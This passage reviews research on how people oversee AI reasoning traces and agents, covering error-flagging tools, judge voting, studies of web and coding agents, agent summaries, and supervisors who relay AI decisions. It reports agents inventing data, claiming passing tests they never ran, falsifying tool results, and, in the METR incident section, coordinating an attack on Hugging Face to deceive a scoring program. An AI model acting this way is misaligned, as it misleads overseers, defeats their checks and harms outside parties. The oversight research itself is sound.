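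Readers may also value the visual views for something other than error detection. The views helped people explain R1's strategy, which would be useful to a student learning a method or a developer studying a model. But a supervisor who has to approve an answer needs to find errors, and can describe a strategy perfectly while missing a wrong number in the middle of it.

Readers' preferences still matter in practice, because people can't find errors in a trace they don't read. One ReTrace participant admitted to missing insights in raw traces because "I just give up on reading it". The studies so far can't show how much this matters, since they paid people to read. In ordinary work, people might catch more errors with a layout they like because they open it more often. To find out, researchers would have to count both how often supervisors open a trace and how many errors they catch when they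 do.

### Certainty cues and timing

Readers also ask for signs of how sure the model is. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such signs and the timing of the reasoning on 68 people. The reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the reader pressed a button. Each person read six answers to simple factual questions. Half came with sound reasoning and half with a planted flaw. The reasoning ended with a line expressing certainty, a line expressing doubt, or no such line.

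One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model answered no, and the flawed reasoning began by placing Miami in California but still reached that answer.

Timing had no significant effect, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. The single sentence about certainty changed acceptance more than an error in the reasoning did. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed certainty, 91% when it was absent and 84% when it expressed doubt, a range of 12 points. They accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, a difference of 8 points.

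The researchers added these sentences equally to sound and flawed reasoning, so the cues didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound. Many participants still welcomed statements of uncertainty as a way to decide how far to trust the AI. Such statements can help only if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong, and a reader can't tell from one trace whether it does.

The 8-point drop is hard to interpret as success at catching errors, because the answer in the Miami example is right despite the false step, and a reader who rejects it makes a mistake. Sun and colleagues measured how much flawed reasoning damages trust. Participants reported that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary, but this doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong answer.

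### Flagging suspect steps

Instead of asking the model how sure it is, a tool can look for evidence against each step. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built one called ReasonDiag. It first splits a trace into sentences, and a language model decides which of them make a checkable claim and which earlier sentences each claim depends on. The tool then runs two kinds of check:

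- **Facts:** a program searches the web for sources that support or contradict the claim. If the sources conflict, or there are none, the tool flags the sentence.
- **Logic:** a language model translates the claim and its premises into formulas, and a logic solver tests whether the claim follows.

Suppose a trace gives 1992 as the launch year of the Hubble telescope and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction is valid, but Hubble launched in 1990. A web search can catch the false date, and the map of dependencies shows that the final answer depends on it. Red arcs run from each suspect step to the later steps that rely on it, and clicking on a suspect step shows the evidence.

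Chen and colleagues had annotators label the errors in 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. They report two standard measures:

Precision = real errors flagged ÷ all sentences flagged

Recall = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors

ReasonDiag had an average recall of 80% and an average precision of 31%. GPT-5, when simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, had a recall of 66% and a precision of 43%. At ReasonDiag's rates, if a trace had 100 checkable sentences and 10 were wrong, the tool would flag about 26 sentences, including 8 of the errors. The reader could check those 26 sentences instead of all 100, but would miss the two errors among the rest.

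The tool's performance varied greatly between traces. In the longest, which had 154 checkable sentences, it found every error, but only 5% of its flags were correct. In another long trace, 7% of its flags were correct and it missed half the errors. About 44% of all false alarms arose because the tool misclassified an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. Readers can dismiss these false alarms more quickly if they link them to the same early step.

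Two cases show how the tool can help readers find errors. A mathematics student examining a 97-step calculation started from the final answer and followed the red path back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it. In a question about baseball statistics, a machine-learning student found that R1 had first given a figure from memory with the words "but I'm not sure", then used it as if it were established. Someone reading from top to bottom could easily forget the doubt by the time the figure reappeared.

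Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But the study had no plain-text comparison, and it relied on ratings rather than counts of errors found. Such ratings proved unreliable for other formats. Participants found it easier to locate a suspect step than to explain what was wrong with it. For factual errors they could read sources, but for logical errors they saw only the premises and had to work out the fault themselves. When many steps depended on one another, the lines connecting them crossed and became unreadable.

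### Dividing the audit between people and machines

A tool like ReasonDiag leaves every verdict to one reader. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the verdicts among several judges. A language model breaks a trace into goals, strategies, tactics, steps and single operations, and records how they depend on one another. The system sends arithmetic to a program, simpler judgements to language models and difficult ones to people. Several judges vote on each part, and the trace passes if enough of the weighted votes are favourable. The system would also pay accurate judges and keep a public record of their votes.

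The case for voting rests on a standard calculation. If each of k judges errs with probability e, and a correct verdict needs q correct votes, then, leaving aside dishonest judges,

P(correct verdict) = Σ C(k, c) × (1 − e)ᶜ × eᵏ⁻ᶜ, summed over c from q to k

where C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c judges from k. Huang and colleagues use an error rate of 30% for people and 5% for language models as an illustration. Three people who decide by majority would then be right 78% of the time instead of 70%, and three models 99.3% instead of 95%.

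The system was tested with 15 doctoral students in computer science and ten school arithmetic problems. The mixed system had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone and between 0.30 and 0.50 for single language models. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.34 for people alone.

Ten problems are too few to establish an advantage of this size. When the researchers split the traces at random or at fixed lengths instead of by meaning, F1 fell to 0.40. They take this as support for splitting by meaning, but three quite different ways of splitting produced identical scores, which can easily happen in such a small test. School arithmetic also suits the system unusually well, because a program can recompute every sum. In medicine or law, the language models and the people would have to do far more of the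 work. The comparison also scores only the system as a whole, so it can't show whether the people contributed anything that the programs would have missed.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes judges err independently. If three models all misjudge the same 5% of the parts, a majority vote is still wrong 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models share many errors. On 200 annotated traces, single models were right between 52% and 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right roughly 74% of the time, but it was right only 68.7% of the time. The full system reached 72.4%.

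A model may also judge its own reasoning too leniently. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces 44 points more often than those of a much smaller DeepSeek model, which Huang and colleagues interpret as favouritism. But the DeepSeek model also approved GPT-OSS's traces 11 points more often than its own, so GPT-OSS's reasoning may have been better. GPT-OSS-20B was right 60.9% of the time when it judged alone, compared with 34.1% for the mixed system. Removing a biased judge can therefore reduce accuracy if that judge is also the most capable one.

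Splitting a trace also creates difficulties for the people judging it. Each person sees only some of the parts, to protect the developer's secrets. Someone who sees one calculation can't tell that it answers the wrong question, and a missing step doesn't appear in any part. Since most parts are right, a judge can also approve everything and still look accurate. Huang and colleagues suggest hiding parts with known errors among the real ones, to expose such judges and show how many errors the attentive ones miss. They also estimate that each of the five stages of splitting can take 30 to 90 seconds, so a trace could wait two and a half to seven and a half minutes before anyone began to judge it.

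The human reviewers are also a weaker safeguard than they appear, because the system selects which parts they see. If the language model that sorts the parts misses the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the trace, it may classify a subtle mistake as routine and send it to another model instead of a person. To measure this, a test would need to give people a random sample of the parts the models had approved and count the errors they found.

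## Can people oversee the long traces of AI agents?

Researchers designed these layouts and tools for traces that lead to a single answer. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its trace records its reasoning, its actions and what the tools returned, sometimes over hours or days. A supervisor who comes back at the end has far more to read, and an early mistake may have affected everything after it.

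In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people use an agent to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the child price, so it estimated one and used that in its calculation. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Only three of the six people given an estimated price noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Two people noticed the residency assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

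### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

The aquarium question came from the first of three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a research interface that shows the agent's plan and every action, along with summaries and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser. Participants still ended up with a wrong result in 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added, but the basket held only two.

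Participants found the traces wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but did not investigate. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

In the second study, people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

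| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column corresponds to about 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, and each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly, and a flowchart gives little sign of that.

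The third study tested a redesigned interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant screenshot and text, and coloured marks showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original, and half the answers were wrong. The published averages fit these counts:

| | Original interface | Redesigned interface |
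|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but all of that gain came from people accepting two more correct answers. With the redesign, people found errors faster but didn't find more of them, and they were more confident when they were wrong. Both effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence barely excludes it.

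The coloured marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's account, so a step that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. That may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces, and few people would make that effort in ordinary work.

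### Defects that pass the tests

People may miss errors even when there is much less to read. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent on short Python functions. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but did not have to work through a long trace.

Each participant completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had a visible failure, where the supplied tests failed and a comment pointed to the fault. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

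People readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions had done. It ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

In the easiest task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in the 43 cases where the defect survived:

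| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most people who missed a defect had therefore made some effort to check, but lacked a test that could reveal it. In the second round, people were no more likely to check beyond the supplied tests, but they recognised 54% of the defects, compared with 31% in the first. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

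Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.1 when they caught a defect and 3.5 when they missed one.

The researchers also looked for outward signs that people were checking well. Smart glasses tracked where people looked, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and software logged typing and cursor movements. Neither the gaze data nor the watch data reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones. People spent more of their time not typing when they caught a defect (62%, compared with 43% when they missed one), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), probably in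 part because they had to fix what they found.

A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

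### Summaries written by the agent

Developers often skip the full trace and read the message the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone scored 0.20 out of 1.

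Both figures mostly reflect how short the messages are. A typical session had 59 actions and a message with four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even a perfect four-claim message would have covered only 7% of a typical session. "I updated all the tests" would count as one action even if it accurately described twenty edits. The figures don't measure whether a message leaves out something important, which is what a supervisor needs to know.

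The comparison with the agent's plan is more revealing. The researchers sorted the steps in the plan, the actions and the final message into six broad types, such as reading, editing and running commands. They then calculated:

Containment of the message in a record = number of steps in the message that appear in the same order in that record ÷ number of steps in the message

Repair = containment in the plan − containment in the actions

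Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then writes, "I updated the file and all tests pass." The message reports an edit and a test run. Both were planned, so the message's containment in the plan is 1. Of the two, the agent did only the edit, so containment in the actions is 0.5. Repair is 0.5, which means the message is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did.

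The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the actions. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan rather than its actions (a correlation of 0.55). Supervisors who check the message against the plan may therefore be most reassured when the agent has departed furthest from the plan. The measure compares only broad types of action, so it does not prove that any particular message was false.

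Agents' reports do not always match their recorded actions. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the record contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found that the recorded actions supported 36 of them, while the language model they had used as a judge rated 66 as supported. They had chosen the 99 to cover different verdicts, so 36% is not an estimate for all claims. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about using one model to check another's report, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

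### An audit of 1,300 agent traces

In July 2026, about 1,200 of the agents OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks began communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a rare public account of outsiders auditing raw agent traces after a serious incident. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could read about 1,300 raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

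Many of the traces were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Even if each trace were only one million tokens, reading them all would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators first had to check whether they had the right traces. OpenAI initially gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing, and when OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, it estimated that the investigators had about 30%. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, and the investigators identified the likely author of 99 messages in a new sample of 100. METR concludes that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the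 board's activity, although one miss in 100 is also compatible with a gap of about 5%. The check was still valuable because reading the first set more closely would not have revealed what was missing.

The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the traces. These analyst agents searched for particular behaviours and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. People read selected passages and spot-checked the results, but often had to defer to the agents. One analyst agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would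 have noticed if it had.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. Many agents fell into more than one group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

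These motives are also only what the agents wrote, and in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, such statements had little effect on what the model did. Testing whether the same is true here would require running the model again, and the investigators had no access to the main model in the attack. The agents' behaviour does support the conclusion, since most of their activity on the board in the day or so before the attack was devoted to ways of deceiving the scoring program.

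The traces also contain strong evidence that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A search of all the traces found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to alert one.

At least 96 traces contained tool results that the agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed at least one known case, and a more skilful falsification might leave no sign. Falsified results are a more basic problem than a misleading summary, because a supervisor would normally check what an agent wrote against the record of its actions. The investigators also found little reasoning about deceiving people, but could not rule out stronger examples.

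The agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR acknowledges that an investigation covering these questions could take weeks or months. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the raw reasoning to 30. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

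### Are agents pushing people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces text faster than its user can read it and repeatedly asks for permission, so the user starts approving requests without much thought. The user also gets less practice at the work and gradually loses the skill needed to spot mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, they may reward confident, easily skimmed reports that discourage checking even further.

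Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since a tired reader can't make good use of them.

The experiments with web and coding agents support the claim that this kind of oversight is difficult. They give much less support to the claim that it erodes people's skills, because each person took part too briefly. The programmers improved between rounds, after learning how they had done. Evidence of lasting decline comes mostly from research on other kinds of automation and from people's own reports, and the training loop is a prediction.

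Another answer is that people can oversee an agent without watching everything it does, by approving its plan, stopping it at important points and examining a sample of its finished work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures such as requiring approval before consequential actions and reviewing related changes in one batch. Like Huang and colleagues, they also suggest planting errors to test reviewers. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to go back to a faulty step, correct it and continue from there.

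Approving a plan is the weakest of these safeguards on its own. In the coding sessions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. Agents also make some decisions only after they start work. For example, one agent planned to look up aquarium prices, couldn't find one, and made one up, which nobody could have known from reading the plan.

A checkpoint could have caught that estimate before it entered the total. But stopping the agent too often would bring back the careless approvals that Mitchell and colleagues describe, so supervisors have to choose which actions require approval. Irreversible actions are an obvious place to start, and they may be uncommon. Of the 355,942 actions in the coding sessions, only 1,148 matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. Requiring approval for those would have interrupted developers about once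 every five sessions, though no list will include every harmful action.

Sampling finished work takes the least attention, but its value depends on how well reviewers recognise faults. If 2% of an agent's sessions contain a serious fault, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. The chance that reviewers find any falls to about 32% if they recognise only 39% of the faults they see, which is the rate at which the programmers fixed silent defects. An employer could measure the recognition rate by planting errors, then choose a larger sample if necessary. Sampling still can't replace approval for irreversible actions.

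## What do supervisors add between the model and the people affected?

The people affected by a model's output often never see it. A patient hears about a treatment from a doctor, and a student gets a mark that a tutor has approved. The supervisor in between may have to stop bad output, add facts the model lacked, explain the result to the person affected and take responsibility for it.

These tasks need different things from a trace. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan because the applicant went bankrupt three years ago:

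| Task | What the loan officer does | What the trace has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Checks that the bankruptcy happened and justifies a refusal | Claims and steps that are quick to check |
| Add facts | Points out that a hospital bill caused the bankruptcy | A clear account of which facts the model had |
| Translate | Tells the applicant what would lead to a different decision | The factors that decided the outcome, in terms the applicant can use |
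| Answer for the result | Defends or reverses the refusal if the applicant complains | The real reasons for the output, kept on record |

A trace can be good enough for one task and useless for another. The officer can check whether the bankruptcy happened even if the trace is unfaithful. But if the trace cites the bankruptcy as the reason when the model was responding to the applicant's postcode, the officer will give the applicant advice that won't help and later defend the refusal with a reason that played no part in the decision.

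### Adding a fact the model lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use knowledge the AI lacks after reading its reasoning. They recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers defined a good hire with a formula that gave personality fit the most weight (1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education).

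Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw only education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the last 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, whether initial or final.

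The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw only its recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three. The researchers condensed this text from Gemini's own reasoning, so it was closer to the summaries in commercial products than to a raw trace.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
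|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the private fact | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the private fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the private fact | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group agreed with the AI less once they had the private fact, but among those who saw reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less. In the last two rows, the differences between the groups with and without reasoning are statistically significant. Brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening the text is unlikely to solve the problem.

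Suppose a candidate has good education and experience but a poor personality fit, and the participant decides against hiring. The AI, which never had the personality rating, recommends hiring and points to past candidates with similar ratings for education and experience who got the job. A reader who checks each step may find no mistake, because the problem is the missing rating.

By a rough calculation, someone who weighed all three ratings perfectly would agree about 75% of the time with an AI that weighed its two ratings perfectly, if the ratings were evenly spread and the formula accepted half the candidates. People who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI about that often, while people who saw reasoning agreed too often. But those who saw no reasoning may still have disagreed about the wrong candidates.

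"Crowds out" is a strong description of the result, because people who saw extensive reasoning still got more than four fifths of the benefit that the private fact gave people who saw no reasoning. The gain is also measured relative to accuracy on the first 20 candidates, which Chen and colleagues report was slightly higher with reasoning. If reasoning raised that accuracy by one point, only about two points of the 3.2-point reduction in the gain would reflect worse decisions about the last 20.

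The task was also artificial. The private fact came as a number on the same scale as the others, and the researchers told participants that the AI lacked it. A doctor's sense that a patient is holding something back is vaguer, and the doctor may not know what the model has taken into account. Participants had also already judged 20 candidates without the private fact and agreed with the AI about nine times in ten, and nobody told them which decisions had been right. They were lay people. Experts might be more confident in their own knowledge or, as the researchers point out, more easily swayed by reasoning that uses their field's jargon.

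In a lending experiment, Chan (2026, *Preference for Explainable AI*) found that explanations could complement people's private information and make their decisions more accurate, but that people undervalued them even then. An explanation may help most when it shows what the AI has already considered, so that the supervisor can add what else they know. Chen and colleagues suggest studying systems that let people interrupt to ask whether the AI has considered something they know, or that ask people what they know before making a recommendation.

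### Screening new ideas

Written justifications also affected decisions about real applicants. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a health-equity competition should advance to the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, or with the recommendation and a written justification.

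Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry, screeners who saw a justification followed the recommendation 12 points more often if the criterion was a matter of judgement, but the justification made no significant difference if the criterion was factual. A screener can check a fact in the application, but has no similar way to check a well-written opinion.

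The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. But an "expert" was anyone who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, so the result doesn't show that health specialists would be swayed as easily.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a justification. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have spent longer looking for a reason to override it.

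The increased compliance did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but that justifications brought no improvement over bare recommendations. A newer version of the research, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with justifications did not. With justifications, screeners rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

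Some evidence also suggests that promising but unconventional ideas fared worst. Wrongly rejecting an entry at this stage matters more than wrongly passing one, because later judges can still remove a weak entry but may never see a rejected one. However, the panel's view on matters of judgement is only another opinion.

Supervisors can also block good output by trusting the AI too little. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, researchers describe fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of whether a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident.

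### Explaining the result to someone else

A trace that helps a supervisor check a decision may not help them explain it to the person affected. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the automated systems they used. The five finance workers had to tell customers about loan decisions the system had made. One said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

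These workers wanted reasons they could pass on to customers. One asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?", meaning which changes would turn a refusal into an approval. Another described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologize to the one who was refused. A step-by-step account of the refusal might not have helped, because the customer wanted to know why the two cases differed.

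The doctors in the study made the final decision themselves and wanted something else. One radiologist wanted the system to warn when the thickness of the scan slices or the angle of the scan might make it miss a bleed. Trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from, but this could slow down experienced doctors, who preferred short signals.

Lee and colleagues' interviews about scan-reading, loan and scheduling systems do not test whether any kind of explanation leads to better results, but they do show that an explanation may have a second audience. A bank could meet its staff's needs by testing whether customers who follow the advice they are given get a different decision the next time they apply. This would also test whether the explanations are faithful, because advice based on a reason the system hadn't used would often fail.

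General practitioners add knowledge of the patient as well as an explanation. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice, eight of whom used AI daily. One said that a family doctor knows the patient's full history and family, and whether the patient is anxious, whereas AI "throws out information – unfiltered". Four said that patients' own use of AI created uncertainty that doctors then had to deal with. Doctors may therefore have to explain answers that patients got from AI themselves.

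Twelve of the trainees compared AI advice with guidelines or standard references, and nine relied on their own medical knowledge. Six checked the sources the AI supplied, and six questioned the AI further. A trainee's own knowledge is the least reliable check on the topics where the trainee most needs help. Three trainees admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. One said that doctors in a practice turn to AI more readily than they would in a hospital, where they can call a senior colleague. All of this is self-reported, so it is weak evidence of how carefully the trainees check.

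### Deciding what to check

Supervisors given too much output may go back to doing the whole job themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, which they found frustrating and impossible to finish.

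Participants had the answers, a sample solution and the AI's marks, but no account of how the AI had decided on the marks. Regrading the answers was therefore an obvious way to check its work. One participant said the layout looked so much like an exam that they fell back on old habits. Another thought that knowing more about the AI would have made it easier to act as an overseer. But a full trace for each answer would have made the reading load much heavier.

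After thinking about the task, participants proposed checking a selection of the AI's marks instead of all of them. They wanted to see answers given no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where a lost mark would make a student fail. Two groups designed screens with a single button to finish, so that nobody would feel obliged to approve every mark. People supervising this way may find it more useful to know which types of question the AI marks badly than to read its reasoning about each answer. The workshops explored how people approached oversight and did not test whether the new designs helped them find more mistakes.

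Grow Therapy, a mental-health company, has used selective review on a much larger scale. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the company's clients use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations over about ten months. During each conversation, a separate model looked for signs of danger and could pause the conversation and alert the client's therapist, who then decided whether to restore access. Another automated system scored every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety.

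Clinicians reviewed only some of the conversations. They prioritized safety alerts, sampled low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and added a random sample of unflagged ones. They confirmed problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones.

That ratio makes reviewers' time more productive, but most problems could still be outside the flagged group. Suppose the system flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians would find a problem in 20% of the flagged conversations and 5% of the rest. The flagged group then contains 20 problems, and the other 900 contain 45. Reviewers can use the random sample to estimate how many problems the scoring system misses.

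Clinicians' reviews led to at least two changes. The clinicians noticed that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach was siding with clients in conflicts with other people. It had been picking up the client's view over many messages, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach was given.

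The second problem would have been hard to find from a single reply, which might have seemed kind and reasonable. Clinicians could see it because they read whole conversations and knew what a coach was supposed to do. They didn't need a trace to recognise the problem, though engineers might need one to find its cause. The company reports improvements after both changes but doesn't say how large they were or how many conversations clinicians reviewed. Three of the five researchers work for the company, and a fourth advises it.

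Software teams also reserve human attention for what programs can't check. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners. One said that reviewing AI-written code took three to four times as long as generating it. The teams now write more detailed specifications before the AI starts, and use automated tests and style rules to reject code that breaks known requirements. People then judge whether the design makes sense and whether the code will be maintainable.

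One engineer described some of the code that passed its tests as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature after AI-generated changes piled up for months. A team might accept not understanding the code in a short-lived prototype but need to understand every line of a database change. These accounts come from five people, one of whom later became a co-author, so they illustrate how teams adapt but don't show how often those adaptations work.

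### Protection or blame?

To protect people, a supervisor must be able to notice a problem and act on it. Faas and colleagues use four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. A supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can undermine), and the intention to do the job properly.

The finance workers often lacked the first two. Some had seen the system refuse customers because of bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters, and thought it had not considered those circumstances. They had few ways to add that information or change the result, yet they still had to deal with customers' complaints. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry.

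Formal authority may not be enough if it is hard to use. A recruiting director in the same study could follow the AI's recommendation without explanation but had to justify any departure from it to the team. This requirement gives a supervisor a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation, especially when the AI supplies a fluent argument that the supervisor would have to rebut.

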